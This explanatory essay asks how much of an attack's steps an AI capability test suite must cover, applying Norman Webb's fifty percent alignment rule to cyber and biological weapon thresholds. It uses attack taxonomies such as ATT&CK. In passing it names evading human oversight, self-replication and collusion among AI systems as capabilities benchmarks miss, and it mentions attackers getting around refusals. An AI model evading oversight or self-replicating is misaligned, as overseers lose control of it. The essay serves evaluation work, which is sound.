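# How many steps of an attack must an AI capability test cover? The fifty percent rule applied to cyber and biological weapons thresholds

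## What the fifty percent rule says and why it was set there

AI developers and government testing institutes test whether new models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They can't carry out a real attack as a test, so they split the attack into smaller tasks, called a test suite, and give those to the model or to people working with it. The results inform a decision about a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own framework, or a regulation, requires stronger safeguards. No suite covers every part of an attack, so someone has to decide how much a suite must cover for its results to support that decision.

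In the late 1990s, Norman Webb, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, set a numerical rule for judging whether state school tests matched state curricula. He counted a test as broad enough if it touched on at least half of what the curriculum listed under each heading. The question here is whether half is also enough when the list is the steps of an attack.

Suppose an attack on a company's network takes ten steps, and a criminal group can already do nine of them. It can break in and would know what to do with the stolen data, but the defenders catch it every time it tries to move from the first machine to the rest of the network. A tester builds a suite that covers the other nine steps and omits this one, perhaps because it needs a live network with defenders on it and costs too much to build. The suite covers 90% of the attack but doesn't test the one step this group needs help with.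 If the model is good at moving through a network unnoticed, the group can now complete the attack, and the tester doesn't know it. If the model is bad at this, high scores on the other nine tasks make it look more dangerous than it is, at least in this group's hands.

A model's uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or the fall in cost, beyond what the attacker could get from other sources. Security analysts use the military phrase "kill chain" for an ordered list of the stages of an attack. The corresponding list for a biological weapon, from first planning to use, is called an acquisition pathway. Developers tend to test in rounds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that commits the developer to in-depth testing if the preliminary tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". Ruling out a capability requires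 a thorough test, and a test with no task for one of the steps has an obvious gap.

### Webb's four criteria

Webb's method grew out of the Improving America's Schools Act of 1994, a US law that required states to have tests aligned with their curriculum standards. Webb (1997), in *Criteria for Alignment of Expectations and Assessments in Mathematics and Science Education*, proposed twelve criteria for judging alignment, four of which came into regular use. Bowzer and Dyke (2023), in *Educational Alignment*, a review for the research organisation WestEd, describe these as the most widely used alignment methods. They remain standard training material. *Content Alignment in Standards based Educational Assessment Overview* (2025), a module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, takes students through a Webb study step by step.

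In this vocabulary, a standard is a broad requirement, such as analysing a text. An objective is a specific requirement under a standard (some documents call it a "benchmark"), and an item is a single test question. A panel of teachers and subject specialists first agrees on how demanding each objective is. Each reviewer then goes through the test alone and notes which objectives each item tests. Each pairing of an item with an objective is a match, which Webb calls a "hit", and one item can have up to three (Martone and Sireci, 2009, *Evaluating Alignment Between Curriculum, Assessment, and Instruction*). A match records only what an item is about, not whether anyone answers it correctly.

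The first criterion, categorical concurrence, requires at least six matching items for each standard. Webb calculated this minimum by assuming a reliability of 0.1 for a single item and a cutoff at the mean score. He estimated that two equivalent six-item tests would then sort about 63% of students the same way, as masters or non-masters of the standard.

Depth-of-knowledge consistency compares the difficulty of test items with that of their objectives. Reviewers rate both on a four-level scale from recall to extended thinking, and at least half of the items under a standard must be at or above the level of their objective. Spending more time on a task doesn't raise its level. *Webb Alignment Criteria* puts taking a river's temperature every day for a month and graphing it at level 2, and a river study that has to deal with several variables at level 4.

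Range-of-knowledge correspondence concerns breadth, and it is the source of the fifty percent rule. Balance of representation, the remaining criterion, concerns how evenly the hits spread over the objectives that have any. It has a formula:

balance index = 1 − ½ × Σ |1/O − I(k)/H|

Here O is the number of objectives with at least one hit, I(k) is the number of hits on objective k, H is the total number of hits, and the sum runs over the O objectives. If ten hits fall on three objectives as 8, 1 and 1, the differences are 0.467, 0.233 and 0.233, and the index is 0.53. Webb accepts 0.7 or more and calls anything from 0.6 to 0.7 weak. The formula leaves out objectives with no hits, so a test that splits its hits evenly between two objectives and has none on ten others gets a perfect 1. Of the four criteria, only range detects such omissions.

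### The range criterion and the case for half

*Alignment Analysis of Reading Standards and Assessments* (Webb, 2006), a study for the state of Wisconsin, sets out the full range criterion, which applies to each standard separately. The range is acceptable if at least 50% of the objectives under a standard have at least one matching test item. Between 40% and 50%, the criterion is "weakly" met, and Webb thought a shortfall that small could simply be error in the system. Below 40%, the test fails the criterion. One item is enough to cover an objective, and more items on the same objective don't raise the percentage.

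Webb averages the counts from several reviewers, who need not agree. For example, eight reviewers might code a test against a standard with three objectives. If four reviewers find items for one objective and the other four find items for two, the mean is 1.5 out of 3 and the test passes at exactly 50%. It passes even if the reviewers disagree about which objectives the items cover.

Martone and Sireci identify another weakness. A broadly worded objective counts as covered as soon as one item touches any part of it. A curriculum writer who combines five skills into one objective leaves fewer objectives to cover, which makes the criterion easier to meet. They add that reviewers might rate the combined objective as more demanding, in which case the test could fail on depth of knowledge instead. Still, the percentage depends on how finely the list is divided, and this will also be true of a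 list of attack steps.

Webb chose half mainly because he judged that a student should face questions on over half of the domain. The rule as written accepts exactly half, so it doesn't quite match this reason. He also assumes that every objective under a standard deserves equal weight. Without that assumption, counting objectives would not measure breadth. His other reason is that when the items cover more than half of the objectives, a student is less likely to pass by knowing only one.

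However, a test with a limited number of items can cover only a limited number of objectives, so a state that divides its curriculum into many narrow objectives will find 50% harder to reach. Webb allows states to set a stricter level.

None of these reasons explains why the threshold is 50% rather than, for example, 60%. Webb's first version of the rule was much stricter and had no number. In the 1997 monograph, an assessment's range was "acceptable" if the assessment covered nearly all forms of each major idea, and "insufficient" if it left out important forms. Webb's example was a Virginia standard under which students should be able to read bathymetric, geologic, topographic and weather maps. An assessment had to measure all four to match that standard. If each kind of map were a separate objective, measuring two would satisfy the later rule. Forte (2017), in *Evaluating Alignment in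 Large-Scale Standards-Based Assessment Systems*, attributes the 50% level to a study Webb published in 1999.

Webb wrote in 2007 that he had set the acceptable levels, including the fifty percent level, "for primarily pragmatic reasons". His paper, *Issues Related to Judging the Alignment of Curriculum Standards and Assessments*, identifies five unresolved issues in deciding when an alignment is good enough. The Center for Assessment's *Alignment Turns 25 This Year* (2019) quotes his explanation and argues that how good an alignment must be depends on its use. An alignment that is good enough for deciding whether a student needs more help with one unit is probably not good enough for deciding who gets a high school diploma. Deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards seems to require an alignment at least as good as the diploma decision does, and possibly a much better one.

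### The Wisconsin reading tests

The 2006 study is an example of the rule in use. Eight reviewers, six of them from Wisconsin, met in Madison for three days in July. All had worked on alignment studies before. They compared Wisconsin's reading tests for grades 3 to 8 and grade 10 with the state's curriculum. Each test had between 59 and 63 items, and each grade had 12 objectives under four standards. CTB/McGraw-Hill, a testing company, paid for the work as part of its contract with the state.

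Seven grades and four standards make 28 verdicts on each criterion. Counted up from Webb's grade-by-grade results, they come out as follows.

| Criterion | Met | Weakly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical concurrence | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| Depth-of-knowledge consistency | 23 | 2 | 3 |
| Range-of-knowledge correspondence | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Balance of representation | 24 | 3 | 1 |

Range was the easiest of the four criteria to meet. The only weak rating went to the grade 3 test, for the standard on evaluating and extending a text. The test had just three items for that standard, and the reviewers found none on making predictions or applying a theme to other situations.

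The grade 4 test is perhaps more revealing, because it passed on range even though a majority of reviewers tied only two of its 62 items to the same standard. Categorical concurrence requires six, so the test failed that criterion. When the list of objectives is short, a couple of items can cover half of it.

Not all tests pass so easily. Martone and Sireci report that range and depth of knowledge were the weakest areas in Webb's earlier study of mathematics tests in four states. Wisconsin's short lists may explain some of the difference, because Webb notes that long lists make the level harder to reach.

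### A rule about samples

The fifty percent rule makes sense in a school because a test score supports a claim about the student's knowledge of a domain as a whole, and a test doesn't need to cover every objective to support that claim. *Examining the Impact of a Consensus Approach to Content Alignment Studies* (Russell and Moncaleano, 2020) describes the key question of an alignment study as one of sampling, or how well the content of the items represents the domain about which someone wants to make a claim.

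Testing a random half of a list of objectives can give a rough estimate of how much of the whole list a student has mastered, and that estimate is usable for many school purposes. Suppose a student has mastered nine of twelve objectives, and a test samples six of the twelve at random and measures each one perfectly. On average, the student will show mastery of 4.5 of the six, which is the correct 75%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

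The estimate is only that good if the tested objectives are a fair sample of the rest, which Webb's rule doesn't require. A test writer who is short of room may well drop whatever is hardest to put into multiple-choice form. Even then, the error is limited, because a student who has mastered all six tested objectives knows at least half of the list, and half of a reading curriculum is still useful. An intruder who can complete only half of the steps of a network intrusion, however, may gain nothing from them.

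Some educators thought the approach too lenient even for schools. James Popham, a former president of the American Educational Research Association, wrote in ASCD's *An Unintentional Deception* (2008) that it rested on an "insufficiently demanding conception of assessment alignment". He objected more to how items were matched to objectives than to the 50% level. He argued that an item on how maps mark boundaries could count as a match for an objective about planning a route, although it shows little about whether a student can find their way.

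The fifty percent level can be criticized as too low, because federal review guidance from 2015 called for tests aligned with the "full range" of a state's standards. But as Forte points out, no version of the underlying law has ever required every standard to appear on the test. Webb thought that assessing the full range for every student in a large system could be "extremely difficult, if not impossible". He suggested sampling, so that a large group of students would together cover the whole range, but federal guidance at the time prohibited that design for state tests.

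That second reply is persuasive for children, who can answer only so many questions, but weaker for AI models, which can attempt thousands of tasks. The main limit on testing AI models is the cost of building the tasks and, where a test needs human participants, of running them. That cost can justify a gap in a test suite for a while, but it is no reason to call the suite broad enough.

Nobody appears to have published work applying the range criterion to the tests behind AI capability thresholds, so this use of it is a proposal with no track record. *Scaling Item-to-Standard Alignment with Large Language Models* (2025) does the reverse, using language models to match school items to standards. *BenchBrowser* (2026) is closer. It treats the validity of AI benchmarks as a matter of covering the different facets of a capability, and a search of about 70,000 benchmark examples found some facets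 heavily represented and others nearly absent.

The closest study is *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), which counts the questions in existing benchmarks that bear on each capability the EU's rules for AI list as a concern. It found 31 questions on offensive cyber capability and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability, 16 of which came from a single benchmark. It found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research. The study counts questions for each whole capability, the equivalent of one of Webb's standards, so its total of 31 doesn't show which steps of an attack the questions test.

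## Listing the steps that a threshold requires

Coverage is the fraction of an attack's steps that a test includes, so an auditor can't calculate it without knowing how many steps the attack has. Reviewers in a school study start with a list of objectives that the state has already published. The capability thresholds that AI developers publish often describe what an attacker could achieve with a model but not the steps the attacker would have to take. In those cases, someone has to list the steps before anyone can apply a fifty percent rule.

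### Steps and outcomes in the wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains both kinds of wording. It sets two levels for each area of risk. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards even while developing it. The table summarizes the four thresholds that matter here.

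| Threshold | Attacker | Outcome | Steps in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | A novice with a basic technical background | A known threat | None |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or the model itself with tools and equipment | A highly dangerous novel threat, or a regulated or novel one made without human intervention | Engineering and synthesis (second route only) |
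| Cyber, High | Not specified | Cyber operations on a larger scale | Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities (second route only) |
| Cyber, Critical | The model itself, with tools or given only a goal | Working exploits for many hardened systems, or a novel attack from start to finish | Finding flaws and developing exploits (first route only) |

The High biological threshold specifies an attacker, an outcome and a baseline for comparison (the tools available in 2021), but no steps that an auditor could count. It also isn't clear where a list of steps should end. The threshold is about creating a threat, which suggests that the list ends once the weapon exists. But the harm that OpenAI associates with this threshold is more frequent terror attacks, and an attack also requires releasing the weapon. Two auditors could therefore disagree about whether to include release, and both could cite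 the same page.

A model crosses OpenAI's High cyber threshold by removing bottlenecks to larger operations, either by automating operations "end-to-end" against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The second route has two steps, finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. Taken literally, the fifty percent rule would let a tester skip one, because a suite that tests only the finding step has 50% coverage. The first route presumably includes both steps and many more, but OpenAI doesn't list the steps.

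Because the routes in these thresholds are joined by "or", a tester needs evidence for only one route to show that a model has crossed a threshold, but needs evidence on both to rule it out. OpenAI's treatment of Astra, a model it released in September 2026, is an example. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated the Critical cyber threshold in its 2025 wording and announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. It describes a model that can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This is the first route, so the finding didn't depend on testing whether Astra could devise a whole attack. OpenAI would have needed to test that as well to conclude that Astra was below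 Critical.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, gives more detail about steps. It explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The upper two of the three risk tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* mostly repeat the High and Critical wording, but its definitions of the risks mention stages. For cyber offence, it gives vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling as examples of what a model might automate. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it refers to design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use. OpenAI doesn't present either list as something to test against, and a stage such as "operational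 use" could contain most of an intrusion.

Vague wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for identifying risks, which includes modelling how they lead to harm, was 16%. A company that adopted the best practices among the twelve would have scored only 47%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The study recommends that companies base their thresholds on risk models. Companies would then list the steps before setting a threshold, and an auditor could ask for the list.

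### Deriving steps from a risk model

A risk model describes how a particular attacker would get from a starting point to a particular harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) probably gives the best published procedure for building one for cyberattacks. The paper comes from SaferAI, which also scored the twelve frameworks. The procedure is designed to estimate how much economic damage AI could add, but its first half produces the kind of list that an auditor of test suites needs.

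The process begins with scenarios that each combine an actor, a target and a vector, meaning the sequence of events that leads to harm. Actors range from OC1, a hobbyist, to OC5, the most capable states working on their highest priorities. The researchers chose targets by sorting the critical sectors listed by the US and UK governments into four groups. They first took vectors from categories of real incidents, but found that a category like phishing was often just one step of an attack, so they consulted cybersecurity experts and wrote out fuller sequences.

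This left far too many combinations to model. They chose nine:

- phishing by hobbyists (OC1)
- data theft using purchased passwords, and break-ins by criminals who sell the access to others (both OC2)
- denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small companies and ransomware against large ones (all OC3)
- sabotage of small infrastructure facilities and of large ones (both OC4)
- espionage (OC5).

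The pairs of small and large targets are there to explore whether AI lets the same attackers take on better-defended victims.

Some of the reasons for choosing these nine would be a problem in an audit. The researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give non-negligible uplift. That makes sense when modelling time is limited, but a test suite is supposed to measure whether AI gives uplift. They also favoured attacks that have been common in the past. Past frequency is a poor guide to a threshold like OpenAI's Critical level, because one of the two routes to that level is a novel strategy.

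Murray and colleagues took their steps from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit. In ATT&CK, a tactic is something the attacker wants to achieve and a technique is a way of achieving it. The catalogue had 14 tactics at the time. Reconnaissance and resource development come before the break-in (initial access). Once inside, the attacker may run malicious code (execution), keep a foothold (persistence), gain higher privileges, steal passwords, avoid detection (defense evasion), explore the network (discovery) and move to other machines (lateral movement). The remaining four tactics are collecting data, controlling the compromised machines remotely, getting the data out (exfiltration) and doing damage (impact). The researchers had considered mapping every path through one typical network instead, but decided that a single network couldn't represent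 all the others, that data on specific networks was too sparse, and that experts would have had to estimate too many numbers.

Few attacks use all 14 tactics, so for each scenario the researchers kept only the tactics whose failure would clearly stop the attack. They left out tactics that only improve the attacker's chances. This test for necessary steps is the most useful part of the procedure for an auditor. The researchers acknowledge that the test is a simplification, as is treating each remaining tactic as a plain success or failure. They also give each tactic a single probability, even if the attacker uses it repeatedly. For example, lateral movement appears on the list once even if an intruder has to move between machines five times.

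They made some exceptions that an auditor should not copy. In some scenarios, they set reconnaissance and resource development to a 100% chance of success. They reasoned that an attacker who fails at these steps never starts, so they counted such failures by lowering the estimated number of attacks per year. Sometimes they also left out defense evasion, because the chances of success for other tactics already reflected whether the attacker got caught. These choices make sense for estimating total expected damage. In a coverage audit, however, they would remove steps that the attacker still has to complete, or make those steps look too easy to need a test. If a model's main effect is to let people start attacks they could never have prepared before, an auditor working from the shortened list could miss that effect.

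### AND, OR and CHOICE

Murray and colleagues split some tactics further into techniques, and use three kinds of logic gate to describe how the techniques combine. Under AND, the attacker has to succeed at every technique. Under OR, the attacker can try all the techniques in the same attack and needs only one to succeed. Under CHOICE, the attacker can try only one technique in an attack, and it has to succeed.

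Suppose a tactic has two techniques that succeed independently, one 60% of the time and the other 50%. Under AND, the attacker succeeds 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5). Under OR, the attacker succeeds 80% of the time, because the attack fails only if both techniques fail (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). Under CHOICE, the attacker succeeds 60% of the time after picking the better technique and 50% otherwise.

When a test covers one of two techniques, a simple count of steps gives 50% coverage whether the gate is AND, OR or CHOICE, but the meaning of the test result depends on the gate. If the gate is AND and the model is useless at the tested technique, the test shows that the model doesn't get the attacker through this tactic. If the gate is OR or CHOICE, the same result shows very little, because the attacker may get through with the other technique. A good score is enough to show that the attacker can get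 through an OR gate, but not an AND gate, which also requires the untested technique.

The researchers split a tactic into techniques only where AI's abilities would differ between the techniques and where the techniques were essential to the scenario. They left a tactic whole if attackers nearly always succeed at it, or if nobody really knows how the attacker would proceed, which is often the case with states. The list of steps for a ransomware gang may therefore be more finely divided than the list for an intelligence agency. That's reasonable in a risk model, but it means that 60% coverage of one scenario isn't comparable with 60% coverage of another.

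### Two benchmarks for every step

The procedure produces careful lists of steps, but the tests used with them are much less thorough. Murray and colleagues looked at two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model for scoring. They used either Cybench or BountyBench for every factor in all nine models. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, the kind used in hacking competitions, on subjects such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws, and the AI has to detect, exploit or patch them.

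Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information. The researchers identify this as a gap, along with other steps that require very different skills from the benchmark tasks. Social engineering is a large gap because it is the core of the hobbyist phishing scenario. For the untested steps, the researchers assumed that a model's score on the technical tasks gives some indication of its ability.

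Nine cybersecurity experts then turned benchmark scores into probabilities for one scenario, and language models playing the role of experts produced estimates at scale. The results suggest that AI gives more uplift for execution, impact and initial access than for the other eleven tactics. But every estimate started from a score on one of the same two benchmarks, so the ranking reflects the estimators' beliefs about the tactics more than any separate test of them. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. An auditor can use the lists without accepting the estimates, and would then find that many steps have no task that tests them directly.

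### How the list can decide the result

A test suite might have four tasks. In the first, the model gathers information about a target company. In the second, it breaks in through a flaw in an internet-facing service. In the third, it keeps its access after a restart or a password change, and in the fourth, it gets stolen data out of the network.

An auditor might compare this suite with the Cyber Kill Chain, a widely used list from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. It has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The four tasks match reconnaissance, exploitation, installation and actions on objectives, so the suite covers 57% of the stages and meets the fifty percent rule. Another auditor might use ATT&CK, as Murray and colleagues did. The same tasks match four of its 14 tactics (reconnaissance,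 initial access, persistence and exfiltration), or 29%. The suite then fails the rule, and its coverage is well below the 40% that Webb would have called weak.

ATT&CK has also changed since then. In April 2026, MITRE split defense evasion into two tactics, stealth and defense impairment (*Updates*, 2026). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list 15 tactics and 227 techniques for attacks on company networks. The results below assume that each of the four tasks uses a single technique.

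| List | Steps | Steps with a task | Coverage | Fifty percent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Kill Chain | 7 | 4 | 57% | Met |
| ATT&CK tactics before April 2026 | 14 | 4 | 29% | Not met |
| ATT&CK tactics, October 2026 | 15 | 4 | 27% | Not met |
| ATT&CK techniques, October 2026 | 227 | 4 | 2% | Not met |

The change from 14 to 15 tactics makes little difference here, but it could matter for a suite near 50%. A suite that covered seven of the old tactics, none of them defense evasion, had exactly 50% coverage and passed. On the new list, the same suite covers 47% and is only weakly acceptable, even though its tasks have not changed.

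These lists are all valid, but they group the steps of an attack differently. Lockheed Martin's Kill Chain has fewer stages partly because its last one, "actions on objectives", can include moving from machine to machine, collecting files, sending them out and encrypting what remains. ATT&CK, unlike the Kill Chain, has a separate tactic for moving through a network, the step at which defenders always caught the criminal group in the earlier example. A suite could therefore cover 100% of the Kill Chain's stages without including any task on the step that matters most to this group.

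The same thing can happen with biological weapons, as OpenAI's governance framework shows. Its definition of the risk mentions six stages, but its example for the highest tier describes a four-stage pipeline of design, acquisition, production and deployment. A suite with tasks on design and acquisition meets the rule if the auditor counts four stages, because it covers 50% of them, but fails if the auditor counts six, because it covers only 33%. An auditor who wanted a particular answer could choose the list that gives it.

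Whoever writes the list of steps can decide whether a test suite passes. Developers have a reason to prefer short lists with broad steps, especially if they have already built the suite, while a critic could divide the steps until any suite fails. School alignment studies have the same weakness, as Martone and Sireci pointed out about broadly worded objectives. But a state usually writes its curriculum for teachers to use, and changing it just to pass an alignment study would be a lot of trouble. A list of attack steps may have no use outside the audit, in which case nothing else stops its author from adjusting it.

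### Making the list harder to adjust

The simplest safeguard is to fix the list before testing begins, preferably before anyone builds the tasks. Someone who writes the list afterwards knows which steps have no task and can find a reason to merge or drop them. The list should carry a date and identify the versions of the threshold and catalogue it is based on, because both change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, less than three years after version 1.0. In August, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). If new wording or a new kind of attack requires a change during testing, the tester can report coverage on both the old and new lists.

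It would also help if someone other than the suite's builder wrote the list. SaferAI had an outside expert with relevant experience review each of its baseline models, which is better than no outside review but far short of the eight reviewers in Webb's Wisconsin study. If two people each wrote a list from the same scenario, comparing the lists would at least show which steps are a matter of opinion.

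The list also has to state the attacker and the scenario. A step that stops a hobbyist may be routine for an intelligence agency. OpenAI's High cyber threshold doesn't specify an attacker, and the corresponding tier in its governance framework adds only that the uplift goes to "small organizations", so the auditor has to choose one and should explain the choice. The size of the harm can also affect the number of steps. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the governance framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An attacker might cause a billion dollars of damage by crippling one large company, but causing hundreds of billions would probably require the additional step of spreading the attack across many organisations.

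If a threshold covers several scenarios, each needs its own list of steps and its own percentage, as each standard does under Webb's rule. A test suite might cover nearly all of a ransomware attack and almost none of an attack on a power station, so an average would misstate its coverage of both.

Finally, the author should mark which steps are necessary and which are alternative routes to the same end. In a hypothetical data theft, the attacker has to get in, keep access, gain administrator rights, move to the server with the data, collect it and send it out. There are three ways to get in: exploiting a public service, phishing an employee or buying a stolen password. An unmarked list counts each way in as a separate step, so it has eight entries. A suite with tasks for all three and one for sending the data out covers four of the eight, which is 50% and meets the rule. If the three routes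 are grouped under one OR gate, the attack has six necessary steps and the suite covers two of them, or 33%. It has no test for the four steps between getting in and sending the data out.

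## Deciding whether a task tests a step

Once the list of steps is fixed, someone has to read every task in the suite and decide which steps it tests. Task names aren't much help, because a task called "privilege escalation" could require the model to take over an administrator's account or only to answer ten exam questions about how other people have done it.

### The coding procedure

An auditor could copy most of the procedure from Webb's Wisconsin study. After training, each reviewer worked alone, matching each test item to the objective it mainly tested and, where needed, to one or two secondary objectives. If an item belonged under a standard but fitted none of its objectives, the reviewer assigned it to the standard as a whole. If most reviewers did not agree on an objective for an item, the group discussed it, but reviewers could keep their original codes.

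Reviewers of an AI test suite would need to see each task in full, including the instructions, tools, computer environment and scoring rule. They should also finish matching tasks to steps before they see any model's scores. Otherwise, they might be tempted to drop a match because the result is inconvenient.

Reviewers of an AI test suite would probably use the category for leftover items more than the Wisconsin reviewers, who never needed it. For example, a cryptography puzzle from a hacking competition is related to cyberattacks but may not test any step of a particular ransomware attack, in which case it should not count toward coverage. If many tasks fall into this category, either the builder designed the suite for another purpose or the list of attack steps is missing one.

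Secondary matches need more care. Martone and Sireci report that multiple matches confused the reviewers in Webb's earlier four-state study, and that some reviewers wanted to code near matches as well as exact ones. Webb later required all of an item's matches to fall under the same standard, because a test could otherwise appear to support more standards than it did. The equivalent for attacks is to code each scenario separately, so that a task matching a step of a ransomware attack wouldn't automatically count towards an espionage scenario.

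Martone and Sireci also describe a method from the education organisation Achieve that grades how well each test item matches an objective. The top grade is for a clear match and the bottom grade is for none. The grades in between are for items that test only part of a compound objective, and for objectives too broad for anyone to be sure of a match. These grades would be useful for a stage like "operational use" in OpenAI's governance framework, because almost any intrusion task would partly match it. An auditor could report coverage with and without partial matches.

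### How much reviewers disagree

In Wisconsin, pairs of reviewers agreed on an item's objective about 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the grade, and on the broader standard 78% to 87% of the time. The reviewers were experienced and found the 12 objectives clearly written, so reviewers of attack steps may well agree less often.

Some reviewers are also stricter than others. In *Rater Effects and Alignment* (2022), a study of 1,345 test items, the strictest reviewer's average rating was nearly a full category below the most lenient reviewer's. After a statistical model adjusted for each reviewer's severity, 1,180 items (88%) were classified as aligned with their standards. If a suite's coverage is close to 50%, replacing one reviewer could change the verdict.

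Studies of one California mathematics exam show that a verdict on alignment can depend heavily on who the reviewers are. Herman, Webb and Zuniga (2003), in *Alignment and college admissions*, found good overall alignment between the exam and its intended targets. Herman, Webb and Zuniga (2007), in *Measurement Issues in the Alignment of Standards and Assessments*, examined how agreement among reviewers affected the verdict. Their 20 reviewers, a mix of University of California faculty and high school teachers, compared the exam with the university's statement of what entering students should know. The reviewers' judgements varied considerably, and different subsets of the 20 gave different pictures of alignment. An earlier version of the paper, Herman, Webb and Zuniga (2005), adds that the results also depended on how the researchers defined agreement. An auditor who hires three reviewers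 is in effect choosing one such subset, without knowing what other reviewers would have concluded.

Webb's averaging hides this problem. Suppose eight reviewers code a suite against a six-step attack. All eight find a matching task for two of the steps, but only two reviewers find one for each of the other four. Reviewers find matches for three steps on average, so the suite has 50% coverage and passes. If a step counts only when most reviewers agree on it, coverage is two out of six, or 33%, and the suite fails.

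*Alignment of Mathematics State-level Standards and Assessments* (Webb, Herman and Webb, 2006), which Norman Webb co-wrote, found the same effect in real data. Reviewers disagreed substantially about which items matched which objectives. Accounting for this disagreement made alignment look weaker and changed the relative coverage of different standards.

Webb's Wisconsin report treats variation among reviewers as legitimate, partly because one item can test more than one objective. That's reasonable for a reading test, but a stricter rule seems better for attack steps, because a step wrongly recorded as covered might never be tested. Traditional studies of test content often require about 70% of the experts to agree on what an item measures. Under that rule, six of eight reviewers would have to match the same task to a step before the step counted as covered.

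The minority may still be right, especially if only two of the reviewers have worked with the kind of system in the task. So the group should discuss disputed matches before applying the rule, and the auditor should publish the coverage figures from before and after the discussion.

### False matches

Reviewers can all match a task to the same step and still be wrong. Eight reviewers could assign a multiple-choice question about moving through a network to that step because of its subject, even though a correct answer doesn't show that the model can carry out the step. Besides the task and the step, the coding table should therefore record what the model has to produce, how hard the task is compared with the real step, what earns a point, and what tools, instructions and number of attempts the model gets.

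The easiest false match to spot is probably a knowledge question counted as a test of a practical step. The step is something an attacker does, such as installing a program, but the entry for what the model produces is "chooses an answer". Achieve's reviewers similarly compare the verb in an objective with what the test item asks the student to do.

A task can also be practical but far too easy. In the scenario, the intruder may face a large network with defenders watching it, while the task has two machines and no defenders. Reviewers should record this difference in the difficulty column. Webb's depth-of-knowledge criterion addresses the same problem, but it allows up to half of the items to be too easy. An easy task is still useful if the model fails it, because the model probably can't do the real step either. But reviewers code the suite before anyone knows the scores, and if the model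 passes, the step remains untested.

Crediting one task to several steps can be legitimate if the model has to complete every step and the scorer records each one separately. If the task scores only whether the model reaches the end, a failure doesn't show which step stopped it. A model that gets stuck at the second step never attempts the third, even though the table lists the third as covered.

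A refusal test measures whether a model is willing to help, rather than whether it can. It records whether the model refuses or complies, while a capability test records whether it completes the task. A refusal therefore doesn't show whether the model could have done the step, and if it could, an attacker who found a way around the refusal would be able to use that ability.

The last kind of false match comes from how the tester runs the task. A good intrusion exercise is a poor measure of a model's limits if the model gets one attempt, vague instructions and no way to run commands. The auditor has to compare the conditions in the table with what the attacker in the scenario would have. A pass still counts, because the model succeeded despite the handicap, but a failure doesn't show that a better-equipped attacker would fail. Since a developer needs failures to argue that a model is below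 a threshold, the auditor should strike out the match until someone reruns the task properly.

### Coding 194,955 questions with a model

Human reviewers can classify a suite of sixty tasks, but not hundreds of thousands of questions. *Bench-2-CoP* compared benchmarks with the capabilities of concern in the EU's rules. It used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into 13 capabilities and nine propensities, meaning behavioural tendencies such as making up facts.

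To check the model, researchers with backgrounds in AI safety, ethics and regulation coded a sample of 597 questions by hand, including at least 30 from each benchmark. They measured how well they agreed with each other on a fifth of the sample and settled disagreements by discussion. They then compared three models with the human codes using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. For capabilities, the humans rejected about a fifth of the matches it made (precision 0.78), and it missed about a quarter of the matches they found (recall 0.76).

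These are good figures for such a large job, but they provide almost no evidence about cyber and biological questions, because those are very rare in the collection. If the model's counts of 31 and 17 are roughly right, a sample drawn this way would contain on average about 0.1 questions on offensive cyber capability and 0.05 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability. The researchers probably never checked an example of either. An auditor using a model for coding should give the human reviewers extra questions from the rare categories, including some that the model rejected.

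Five categories had no questions: evading oversight, self-replication, AI research, colluding with other AI systems, and coordinating badly with them. *Bench-2-CoP* argues that these counts would still be zero even with a significant error rate. That's plausible because most of the collection is general knowledge and reasoning questions, but the sample can't establish it.

The study also found false matches in its own results. Processing multiple modalities, such as images and sound, seemed to be the best-covered capability, with 9,502 questions. The largest share, 6,649, came from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, and the vast majority didn't require the model to process anything except text. A geometry question could count as multimodal if it described a diagram in words. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment with human intent were philosophy exam questions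 that tested knowledge of ethical theories.

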